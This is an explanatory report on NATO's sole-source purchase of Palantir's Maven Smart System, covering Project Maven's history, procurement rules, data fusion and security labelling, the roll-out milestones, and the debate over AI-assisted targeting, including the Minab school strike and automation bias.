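# NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations

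## From Project Maven to NATO's six-month purchase

Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) is military software that the US company Palantir Technologies supplies to NATO. It combines records from separate databases into one picture and applies AI to the result, including large language models, which read and write text. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) signed the contract on 25 March 2025. In its announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the agency listed the intended uses as planning, combining intelligence, speeding up decisions, and targeting, the military process of finding, checking and approving what to attack.

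NCIA buys and runs the alliance's information technology. It bought the system for Allied Command Operations (ACO), which plans and carries out all alliance operations. ACO's headquarters is SHAPE, the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe, in Mons, Belgium. ACO set the requirements and its staff use the software. NCIA had to confirm that the finished system met those requirements.

The US military has used its own Maven system for several years. Poland signed a contract for another in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Facts about one system may not hold for another, and most of what the public knows about performance comes from the American one.

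### The American programme

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In the memo, Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a new team to speed up the department's use of machine learning. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that surveillance drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work therefore gave the team the narrow first task of providing software to detect and classify objects in video from drones flying in the campaign against the Islamic State, and alert analysts to them. The team was to organise the labelling of training data, find the computing power, and fit the resulting algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

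In an account the Department of Defense published the same year, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the work, said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. The team started with six members. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team's software was soon in use against the Islamic State, whereas most defence programmes take years or decades to reach the battlefield. The American programme therefore moved quickly from the beginning, and NATO would later advertise the speed of its own purchase.

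Google was Project Maven's initial contractor. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association. Palantir's role in the programme grew, and its platform for combining data became a core element.

Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* dates Maven Smart System, the product NATO eventually bought, to 2021 and describes it as a spin-off from the image-recognition work. Image recognition finds a vehicle in a frame of video, while Maven Smart System organises data from many secret and public sources into one searchable database. A staff officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary or social-media reports of unrest without going through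 several incompatible systems. It can also display what image recognition has found, which is one reason people confuse the two.

The division of Project Maven between different offices made the confusion worse. Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon's Flagship AI Program* (2022) reported that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses imagery and maps, had announced in April 2022 that it would take over the project's imagery AI. Other parts went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In 2023 the NGA's share became a "program of record", a programme with its own line in the US defence budget, under the name Maven. From then on, different offices were in charge of Maven, which analysed images, and the Maven Smart System, which combined data.

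According to DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*, NATO warned in its release that readers should not confuse its new system with the NGA's Maven programme. NATO bought Palantir's data platform and did not join the NGA's programme, so the results that the NGA reports for its image recognition do not measure the performance of MSS NATO. But the platform and the programme were never fully separate. Palantir's AI is a component of the NGA programme's infrastructure, and the NGA still had duties in administering the US Maven Smart System in March 2026, when the Pentagon ordered their transfer.

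The US contracts grew quickly once the system left its trial phase. In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the contract would expand access from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a particular function. One of the five was European Command, in Stuttgart. Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, said the step would move something built "in prototype and experimentation" into production. Palantir received a further contract of nearly $100 million in September 2024 to extend the system to each US military service.

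In May 2025, two months after NATO signed, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the $480 million contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Officials cited expected demand, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). The government places orders under the contract as it needs them, so both figures are upper limits, not amounts spent.

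Then on 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven Smart System itself become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Every US combatant command was already using the system by then (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The new status adds a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this was as permanent a position as a program can get.

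Some people had doubts about the change. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology credited Maven's growth to how little structure it had, and wondered whether formal status would now "squash the innovation". A former senior defense official complained to the same outlet about a lack of transparency.

When NATO signed in March 2025, the American system was ten months into its first large production contract, and its main customer would not decide to make it permanent for almost another year. NATO was an early buyer of a product that was in heavy use but had not been through a long formal US acquisition.

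### How NATO bought it

NCIA has not given a start date for the purchase, but said it took "only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system" and called it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. Counting back from the signature puts the requirement at about late September 2024, four months after the US contract for wider use.

At some point in those six months, the allies agreed to a sole-source procurement, a purchase from one named supplier without competing bids. Rozouvan reported this for the defence publisher Janes in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, citing a SHAPE representative. The representative justified the choice by saying the software was "active and proven" in nine NATO countries and already used in real operations.

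That is a sensible argument for an alliance. NATO has struggled for decades with members whose equipment does not work together, down to fuel nozzles that do not fit a neighbour's tanks. If nine members already work with a system, the headquarters that coordinates them benefits from having it too, an advantage that a better but unfamiliar product would not offer. But the statement is weak evidence. It does not name the nine nations or specify whether they had bought the software themselves or were working with it alongside US forces. It also does not explain whether "proven" means that the system passed a formal test or that its users were satisfied. SHAPE was not a neutral judge either, because it wanted the system.

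NCIA and Palantir finalised the deal on 25 March 2025, and NATO announced it on 14 April. Palantir's shares rose about 8 percent that morning. NCIA expected ACO to begin using the system within 30 days of the announcement, and Janes gave the expected date as May 2025.

Maven had not yet gone through NATO's own trials when it was first used. An official at NATO's other strategic command, which is responsible for developing the alliance's forces, told Janes in April 2025 that Maven would be demonstrated at that year's main exercise for checking whether allied systems work together. For technical reasons, organisers would not officially test it alongside the other systems. Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability only on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

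### The rule and the exception

NATO normally buys through competition. NCIA's *Our Procurement Methods*, which describes the agency's earlier procedures, lists international competitive bidding as the standard method under formal bidding. The agency first publishes a notice of intent with a timetable and a summary of what it wants. Interested companies go to their own governments, whose delegations at NATO nominate them with a declaration of eligibility. Nominated companies then receive the full invitation and submit sealed bids.

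For a well-defined need, NCIA takes the cheapest bid and checks whether it meets every technical requirement. If it does, that company wins and nobody evaluates the other technical offers. For complicated systems, the agency can use a "best value" method, which scores technical quality and price with weights disclosed to bidders in advance, so a more expensive bid can win.

NCIA pays for much of what it buys with common funding, the shared budgets to which member states contribute. Only companies from the states funding a purchase may bid for it, so a purchase funded by all the allies is open to companies from all of them. NCIA did not name the budget behind MSS NATO in its announcement, and the SHAPE representative's remarks to Janes do not make it clear.

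NATO adopted a new procurement policy on 22 July 2025, after the Maven purchase, with the aim of "procuring faster and procuring more" (NATO, 2025). The policy did not govern the Maven deal because, according to NCIA's *Procurement* page, purchases begun before that date follow the earlier procedures. The older bidding rules were still in use at the time of the deal. On 17 March 2025, eight days before the Maven deal was signed, NCIA invited quotations for software that controls privileged access to computer systems. NCIA's *Request For Quotations (RFQ)* (2025) cites the 1996 edition of NATO's procedures for international competitive bidding and decisions by NATO's investment committee from 2022 and 2023.

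NATO's *Bi-Strategic Command Procurement Directive* (2004) gives an idea of what the older practice required of a buyer who wanted to skip competition. It covered purchases by the strategic commands' own headquarters, so it cannot settle what NCIA had to do twenty years later. It allowed exceptions for security, operational urgency, standardisation and "other practical considerations". Each exception needed a written justification on file, and the largest also needed a budget committee's approval. Officials had to try a limited competition before a sole-source purchase wherever they could, and they could not plead urgency if they had caused it by acting late.

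The *Procurement Policy for NATO Common Funding* (NATO, 2025) is more relaxed about the grounds for sole-source purchases. Its examples include urgency, interoperability with existing systems, savings in cost and schedule, and officials' judgment that only one vendor is capable. The list is expressly open-ended. However, above €1.6 million, an agency still cannot choose sole source on its own, even for off-the-shelf software. It has to ask the budget or investment committee, and approval covers a specific vendor.

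No public document shows which exception NATO used for Maven. The nine-nations argument suggests standardisation or interoperability, and officials' pride in the speed of the purchase suggests urgency, but both are guesses based on what officials told the press. Urgency would justify an interim purchase, followed by a competition once the pressure had eased. The interoperability argument gets stronger with each new user, so it would favour Palantir again at the next renewal.

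### How unusual six months was

Two competitive purchases give a sense of the normal pace. In the first, NCIA wanted new missile-defence functions for the software that gives NATO commanders a shared map of the situation. It issued its notice of intent on 6 August 2021 and was still answering bidders' requests for clarification nearly four months later, in its *Amendment 1* (2021) of 1 December.

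The second tender was for support of NATO's communications infrastructure, including the maintenance of hardware, software and licences. The notice of intent went out on 29 July 2022, and NCIA's *Invitation For Bid (IFB) No. IFB-CO-115751-NCI CLS* (2023) followed more than six months later, on 6 February 2023. Maven's six months are counted from an earlier stage, when the requirement was outlined. Two tenders are a small sample, and the second was mainly for services, but both had still not reached a contract after most or all of the time Maven took.

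Formal waiting periods explain only a little of this. Under the current *Procedure for NATO Competitive Procurement*, which NATO (2025) adopted along with the new policy, national delegations get up to 20 days' minimum notice of a large purchase, bidders get at least 35 days, and the agency must wait another 15 days between choosing a winner and signing, for a total of ten weeks. The rest of the time goes to writing specifications, answering questions and evaluating bids, and a dispute from a losing company can suspend the award until it is resolved. A sole-source purchase avoids nearly all of that, including the 15-day pause. Most of the ordinary process did not take place, so the six months is not evidence that NCIA had learned to run it faster.

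Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, told the Financial Times that the speed was "insane by defence standards". RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) reproduces the remarks. Sylvia said software typically takes years to get through purchase, certification and deployment, and is out of date by the end. This comparison slightly overstates Maven's speed, because the six months cover only the purchase. The time from the requirement in about September 2024 to full technical capability in June 2026 is about 21 months. That is probably still quick for a classified NATO system, but much less unusual than six months.

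### What NATO gained and gave up

ACO could start work in 2025 with software that thousands of Americans were already using, including at the US headquarters for Europe. It avoided the problem Sylvia described, of receiving a system years late. Buying an existing product also carries less risk that the supplier never delivers than holding a competition for a newly developed system.

However, "proven" best describes the American version. NCIA's general manager, Ludwig Decamps, described MSS NATO as "customized", and a headquarters serving 32 countries has to handle permissions and national restrictions that a single country's military does not. A record of use in the United States is therefore good evidence that the underlying platform works, but weaker evidence about the version NATO bought.

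Without rival bids, NATO had no competing price to compare with Palantir's and no side-by-side test of what other companies could do. Perhaps no other company had a comparable product in 2024. Market research could have supported that conclusion, and NATO's committees may have seen some, but SHAPE publicly argued that Maven was in use, which is different from arguing that no other product would do. Negotiators can still get a fair price from a single supplier, and are supposed to try under the 2025 policy, but their position is weaker when the supplier knows that the customer has already chosen.

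Buying Maven without a competition also left outsiders with less information. In a competition, the agency must write down its requirements and its criteria for judging offers, and at least the bidders see them. The first official announcement of the Maven purchase came after the contract was signed. The current policy allows this because it does not require public notice when the agency already knows which vendor it will approach.

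NATO has not released the contract's value, according to Breaking Defense, and neither NATO nor Palantir would comment on the terms to DefenseScoop. The $480 million mentioned in DefenseScoop's article is the value of Palantir's May 2024 contract with the Pentagon. That contract covers five large commands and thousands of users over five years, so it can't be used to work out NATO's price. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* that Poland's contract is worth $300 million, but that contract covers every branch of a national military and is of little use for estimating the cost of equipping NATO's operational headquarters.

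## How the system combines data and who uses it

MSS NATO draws on data from systems that NATO's headquarters already had, and those systems stay in place. According to remarks from Allied Command Operations that Rozouvan quoted, the software is meant to let staff share data from older systems, outside applications and custom tools "in ways that were previously off-limits".

### Why the data was hard to combine

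Armed forces buy sensors and databases separately, and many of these store data in formats that other systems cannot read. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer on the American version by the Washington think tank CSIS, US analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is a rough figure from the man who ran the replacement, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

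NATO has the same difficulty across 32 countries, each with its own older systems, classification rules and data standards. Colonel Arnel David of the US Army directs Task Force Maven, the small team at SHAPE that introduces and develops MSS NATO. He listed these obstacles in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed* and considers the largest barrier cultural and bureaucratic, not technical.

A government may also want only some allies to see an image, or may allow its use for planning but not for attack. Database owners traditionally protected such material by controlling who could get into the database. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the weakness of this "walled garden" is that anyone who gets in has access to everything. Combining data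 across the alliance therefore requires a common way of describing it and access rules that stay with each item when it is shared.

### From the source to the map

The American version's sources include supply records, drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS reports that one US command was drawing on 179 sources in 2024. NATO's version is smaller. According to AFCEA, David told a conference in Brussels in 2026 that the task force had connected 15 systems in less than a year. The full list is not public, but Lubecke named NATO's joint targeting system, its Intelligence Functional Services, and Joint Operations Center Watch, which operations centres use to log events.

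NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* describes a separate programme that brings national and commercial satellite data to Allied Command Operations and was ready for first use in December 2025. A link from this programme to MSS NATO would make sense, but NCIA does not mention one.

The software translates each incoming record into a common form using an ontology, a shared model that turns records from different databases into linked objects such as units, places and pieces of equipment. In David's example, the ontology classifies a jet as an "air platform" that has certain weapon systems. If one country's database lists a "jet" and another's lists a "fighter aircraft", both become the same type of object with the same set of properties, and a search for air platforms finds both.

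Two records of the same type of object may describe different ones, so software generally compares their identifiers, positions and times to decide whether to join them. Suppose a satellite image shows a missile launcher beside a village at nine in the morning, and an intelligence report places an air-defence battery near the same village. If the software joins the two records correctly, an officer can see what the launcher is, where it stood and which unit owns it. This process is called data fusion. How MSS NATO decides on a match is not public.

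The task force is also building what David calls data lineage, an audit trail of where each item came from, when someone changed it and which application processed it. An officer who doubts a recommendation can use it to trace the underlying records.

Users see the combined data on a map and can search it. A video Task Force Maven published in June 2026 shows a map interface in NATO's version. Breaking Defense reported that users of the American version can arrange their own screens and add tools from other companies while everyone works from the same data.

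Staff can also build applications on top of this. David said at the Brussels conference that there were just under 50, and on social media on 30 June 2026 that there were more than 50. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and the UK have connected products to the system, and David expected ten more prototypes from a NATO innovation programme that had received 425 submissions.

### Labels that stay with the data

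The access rules depend on metadata labels, machine-readable information attached to data that sets out who may see it and what they may use it for. NATO standardization agreement (STANAG) 4774 sets the format of confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778 covers how to bind them to the data. NATO's architecture guidance calls for applying both standards to every data asset that users post to a shared space.

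Isode (2026), which sells military messaging software, published an example label from NATO's 2025 interoperability exercise. The label names the policy that defines its permitted values and gives the classification as SECRET. Its "Releasable To" category has the value AUS, for Australia. The label also has a creation date in April 2025 and a review date in April 2034.

When someone asks for the item, the software checks its label against that person's clearance under the named policy. An Australian officer cleared for SECRET gets the item, but an officer with an equivalent clearance from a country not on the release list does not.

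The second standard, STANAG 4778, is meant to keep labels from being separated from their data or attached to other data. It lets a sender attach several labels to one object, so a single sensitive paragraph in a report can have a stricter label than the rest. The sender can also add a digital signature, which the recipient can use to verify that the label is valid, that it belongs to this data, and that nobody has altered the data since it was signed.

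The signature is optional, and NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers bindings "of various types and strengths", so a system could comply with the standard and still use a weak binding. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports David's statement that MSS NATO complies with both agreements. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that the protection is cryptographically bound to the data object, which would be the strong form. Neither officer cited a published test.

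### The image tagged "not for targeting"

Labels can restrict how data is used as well as keep it secret. Lubecke gives the example of a commercial image that a nation shares with NATO on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. NATO staff tag the image's metadata with that restriction. The software then keeps it out of the workflows that officers use for targeting, though the image can still be available for other work. Previously, the restriction held only if everyone who handled the image remembered it.

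Unlike the Australian label, the tag restricts what the data can be used for, so it applies even to an officer with every clearance. Lubecke did not say whether the tag is part of a STANAG 4774 label, which has room for extra categories, or separate metadata bound in the same way.

Mistakes can still happen, despite the claim that they are now impossible. If the nation forgets to state the condition, or a staff member forgets the tag, the software has no restriction to enforce. It could block the use of untagged images in targeting by default, but Lubecke did not say that it does. A digital signature would not catch the error either, because it would only confirm that the label had not been changed. Restrictions can also be lost when software converts labels to a format that has no equivalent for them. Isode expects some older systems with their own label formats to remain in service for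 a long time.

People can also bypass the tag by accident. An analyst might see a launcher in the restricted image while doing permitted work and enter its coordinates as a new record. Unless the software copies the image's restriction on targeting to that record, or the analyst adds it by hand, users can then use the coordinates for targeting.

The system can be wrong even when its labels are correct. The launcher by the village may have driven off at ten o'clock, so a correctly labelled image shows it in a field that is now empty. Users could find the image's age in the audit trail if they checked. The software may also have merged two launchers a few kilometres apart into one. The map would then show only one launcher, possibly with the position of the first and the identity of the second. The opposite error would show one launcher as two.

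A wrong match can be harder to notice in a shared picture because everyone sees the same mistake, whereas two separate databases that disagree give an analyst a reason to check. Merging also complicates security labels. Isode explains that software can generally compare a label only with a clearance, not with another label, so a record built from two sources with different restrictions needs a further rule to determine its label. How often MSS NATO makes any of these errors is not public.

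### What the AI parts do

Much of the system described so far is ordinary data management, with AI making the data easier to search and use. In the American version, object-detection models scan satellite images or drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. A person then confirms or rejects the label. The software can also import detections from another company's model. NATO has published much less about object detection in its version.

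Language models let users ask questions in ordinary words and get summaries. American users can also have the models process uploaded documents, or build assistants that draw on the system's data. This makes the access rules more important, because a summary can reveal what is in a record the reader isn't allowed to open. Lubecke acknowledged that running language models over large collections without a framework of controls risks exposing nations' data. To be safe, the software has to filter the records before the model processes them, and the summary also needs a label.

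In a statement on the Joint Warfare Centre's site, SHAPE says MSS NATO can support any AI model and names those of Mistral, a French company, and Meta, an American one, with more planned. The platform supplies the data, and NATO can in principle replace the model, though American experience suggests that this takes work. The US version relied on Anthropic for its language models until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon in 2026. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, then explained that officials could not simply turn on other models because classified systems need so much integration. The two companies SHAPE names are therefore better evidence of which models MSS NATO can use than the claim that it supports any model.

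NATO has described the system's use in writing exercises more fully than any other use. The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, designs and directs the alliance's largest headquarters exercises. Its staff script the events and incidents that the headquarters in training will respond to. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026) reported that they now use MSS NATO to automate part of that work and can show colleagues a working version of a new tool within days. The centre's data manager said the team was still finding out where AI speeds up production and where the work needs "a human touch".

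### The roll-out

MSS NATO first appeared in an exercise in May 2025, during STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025. SHAPE operators completed acceptance tests in July, according to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*. In August, more than 100 people attended training at Stavanger, which had one course for general users and another for developers (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). David said there that the next exercise would be the command's "first real test" of the technology.

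That exercise, STEADFAST DUEL 2025, ran from 22 to 29 October and involved about 7,000 people. NATO's three joint force commands, the operational headquarters at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, trained at the same time and around the clock. NCIA (2025) called MSS NATO the "primary platform for warfighting integration" during the exercise. In December the agency declared interim operational capability.

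Even after the system was used in an exercise, not every headquarters had it permanently. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said in March 2026 that SHAPE and Brunssum had it installed and that Norfolk would follow in April or May. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) also quoted him as saying that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". The remark, made a year after the purchase, is one of the more cautious by a senior officer on the subject.

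By the end of the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 on 13 May, all of Allied Command Operations' headquarters were using the system, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026). About 8,000 staff took part. Nearly 550 people at the centre used MSS NATO to help run the exercise.

### What "full technical operational capability" means

SHAPE used this phrase to describe the milestone of 22 June 2026. Four days later, NCIA's acting chief operating officer confirmed in a letter to SHAPE that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately granted full security accreditation, which is formal permission to run the system on the classified network. David said the accreditation covered exercises, missions and everything else.

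Journalists have been less careful with the wording. Rozouvan and SIGNAL Media both wrote "full operational capability", omitting "technical", while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November 2026 that the system had reached "initial operating capability" earlier in the year. SHAPE's phrase is the narrowest description of the June milestone. It means that the agency responsible for delivery judged that the software met the customer's requirements. Those requirements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were. Accreditation concerns whether the system can protect classified information, and a secure system can still mistakenly record two launchers as one.

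Neither decision shows that a headquarters with MSS NATO makes better or faster decisions than one without it. To show that, NATO would need a test such as having two comparable staffs work through the same scenario, one with the software and one with the older tools, and comparing their times and errors. SHAPE publicised a different test result, that MSS NATO automated scripting and the opposing forces' responses during STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, which is evidence that the software helps produce exercises.

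NATO may have better evidence internally. Its other strategic command, Allied Command Transformation, sent observers to STEADFAST DUEL 2025 to support experiments that included a command system with language models, almost certainly MSS NATO. Neither *STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (Kucukaksoy and Lester, 2025) nor *Integration in Motion* (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) gives results from those experiments. The observers belonged to the alliance, so a published report would not have been independent, and no outside evaluation of MSS NATO appears to be public.

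The adoption figures also come from the project's own staff, and they are hard to reconcile. David told SIGNAL Media after the June milestone that the system had more than 10,000 users. NCIA wrote in its annual report, dated July 2026, that full capability would support "over 1,000 users across Allied Command Operations". Both can be true if NCIA was giving a minimum requirement and David was counting every account, but neither explained how users were counted or said how many log in regularly. David also told Defence iQ, before a January 2026 conference, that the platform already had hundreds of "builders". Months later, he told the Brussels audience to expect hundreds by the end of the year. Perhaps the earlier number included everyone who had taken a course.

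Access to the system has spread faster than staff have changed how they work. Everyone in Allied Command Operations could use MSS NATO by late November 2026, and Forces News reported that NATO expected to extend it to the rest of the organisation. The eight-person task force planned to double in size. David said that generals and admirals supported the change, and that the resistance came from mid-ranking officers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

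## What the system does in targeting, and the dispute about it

Maven's use in targeting is much better documented for the American version than for NATO's. The US Army developed it in exercises that outside researchers observed, the Pentagon has demonstrated it in public, and US forces have used it in a large war.

### From a flagged object to an attack

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the targeting sequence that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised with Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they cannot lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign each to a unit, and fire.

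Object-detection software might flag a missile launcher beside a village, and an analyst might confirm the detection. Language models can then search thousands of detections for patterns over time, according to a former Maven technology chief whom CSIS cites.

Next, staff check whether they may attack the launcher. Maven's map can show friendly forces, civilians and places on the no-strike list, a register of sites such as hospitals and schools that forces must not attack. It can show that the launcher is 200 metres from a listed clinic, but it can't show a clinic that nobody has entered in the database. Officers and military lawyers have to judge whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether an attack would harm too many civilians.

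Maven can also help staff rank targets and choose weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said they used it for both in the 2026 war with Iran. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the attack, and an officer can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software sends the request up the chain of command, passes the approved order to the firing unit, and stores the damage assessment afterwards. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand.

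In this documented workflow, a person approves each attack, so Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. But the software influences which objects that person sees, the order in which they appear, and which weapon is listed first.

### What NATO has confirmed

NCIA said in its announcement that MSS NATO "enhances intelligence fusion and targeting". Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke's account of the "not for targeting" tag confirms that the system has targeting workflows. Neither statement establishes whether MSS NATO detects targets itself, recommends weapons or sends orders to firing units, or who must approve a target.

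The American workflow may not fully apply to NATO, because member states own most of the aircraft and missiles used in its operations. During the alliance's 2011 air campaign in Libya, national representatives could refuse missions for their own forces. A similar veto would add a check that a single country's military does not have.

Lubecke expects people to play a smaller part in future land warfare. He told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the course of a fight that is going badly. He was describing future warfare, not a current function of MSS NATO, but his view is hard to reconcile with the assurance that a person will judge each attack. Vice Admiral Morley of NATO's Norfolk command was more cautious, and told Rozouvan that AI should improve decisions under clear constraints.

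### What the performance figures measure

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's study. About 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the US cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war.

To study how the army built the software, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. They did not run a controlled test. The study does not define the "performance" that the two cells had in common, or give error rates for either. The corps was also firing at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked against a real enemy. The comparison is decent evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but very weak evidence that the 20 people chose targets as well as the 2,000 did.

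Air Force Times cites 2024 results in which Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The training images came largely from deserts, which is a concern for NATO, which may have to fight in forests and snow.

These percentages do not show how dangerous the software is to civilians, because they do not separate missed targets from false identifications. Missing a tank is mainly a military problem, but mistaking a bus for a missile launcher could kill the passengers. The figures are also old for this technology. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy rate.

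The journalist Katrina Manson reported that image recognition raised the number of targets US forces could process from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the fivefold increase to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so outsiders cannot check how it was measured.

The Iran war gives some support to the figure of 1,000. O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month. That averages about 430 a day, less than a tenth of the 5,000 that Maven can supposedly process. In July the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International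 Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### How much time people have

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average. If 20 people worked in parallel without a break, they could give each target about 29 minutes of one person's attention. At 5,000 targets a day, they could give each one less than six minutes. A staff of 2,000 could give each of the 1,000 targets 48 hours of one person's time.

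This calculation leaves out a lot. The United States had far more than 20 people working on Iran and had prepared many of the targets over years. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. But people have to sleep, and a proper review needs several people. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander had to share the 29 minutes, each would have less than ten.

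The final decision can be much quicker than that. Manson reported in 2024 that a senior targeting officer estimated he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. According to Probasco, army leaders wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

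If Maven saves an analyst an hour of collecting records, the analyst can spend that hour checking one target thoroughly or processing several more. Feldstein objects that militaries mostly use the time to process more targets.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, but by June the US government had admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base. This was a US operation using the American version of Maven, not MSS NATO.

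The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. It was walled off from the compound between 2013 and 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website.

US forces had several chances to notice. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note did not reach the people who needed it because the relevant systems were not connected. The Pentagon's software for developing targets also contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that three sources told CNN staff ignored these warnings for "expediency". Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also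 blamed reliance on AI, a rushed process and drastic cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians.

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Both accounts could be true, because software can recommend a site that people put on a list years earlier.

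Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be correct in a narrow sense. If Maven received a record of a naval building and displayed it unchanged, the software worked as designed, but it still helped pass an old mistake to the people choosing targets.

Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The public therefore knows about the causes mainly from unnamed officials. The evidence for outdated intelligence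 is strong, since anyone can compare the satellite images, but it is much less certain how much reliance on AI contributed.

### Over-reliance, speed and responsibility

Critics worry most about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Feldstein thinks reviewers already have so little time that mistakes are inevitable.

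The usual reply is that a person makes the decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. This does not answer the objection, because automation bias is a weakness of human decisions. Probasco's study supports a better reply, that trained users do not always defer to the software. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. However, they were working closely with the developers and had regular exercises in which to learn the software's faults, so a newly trained officer in the first hours of a war might behave differently.

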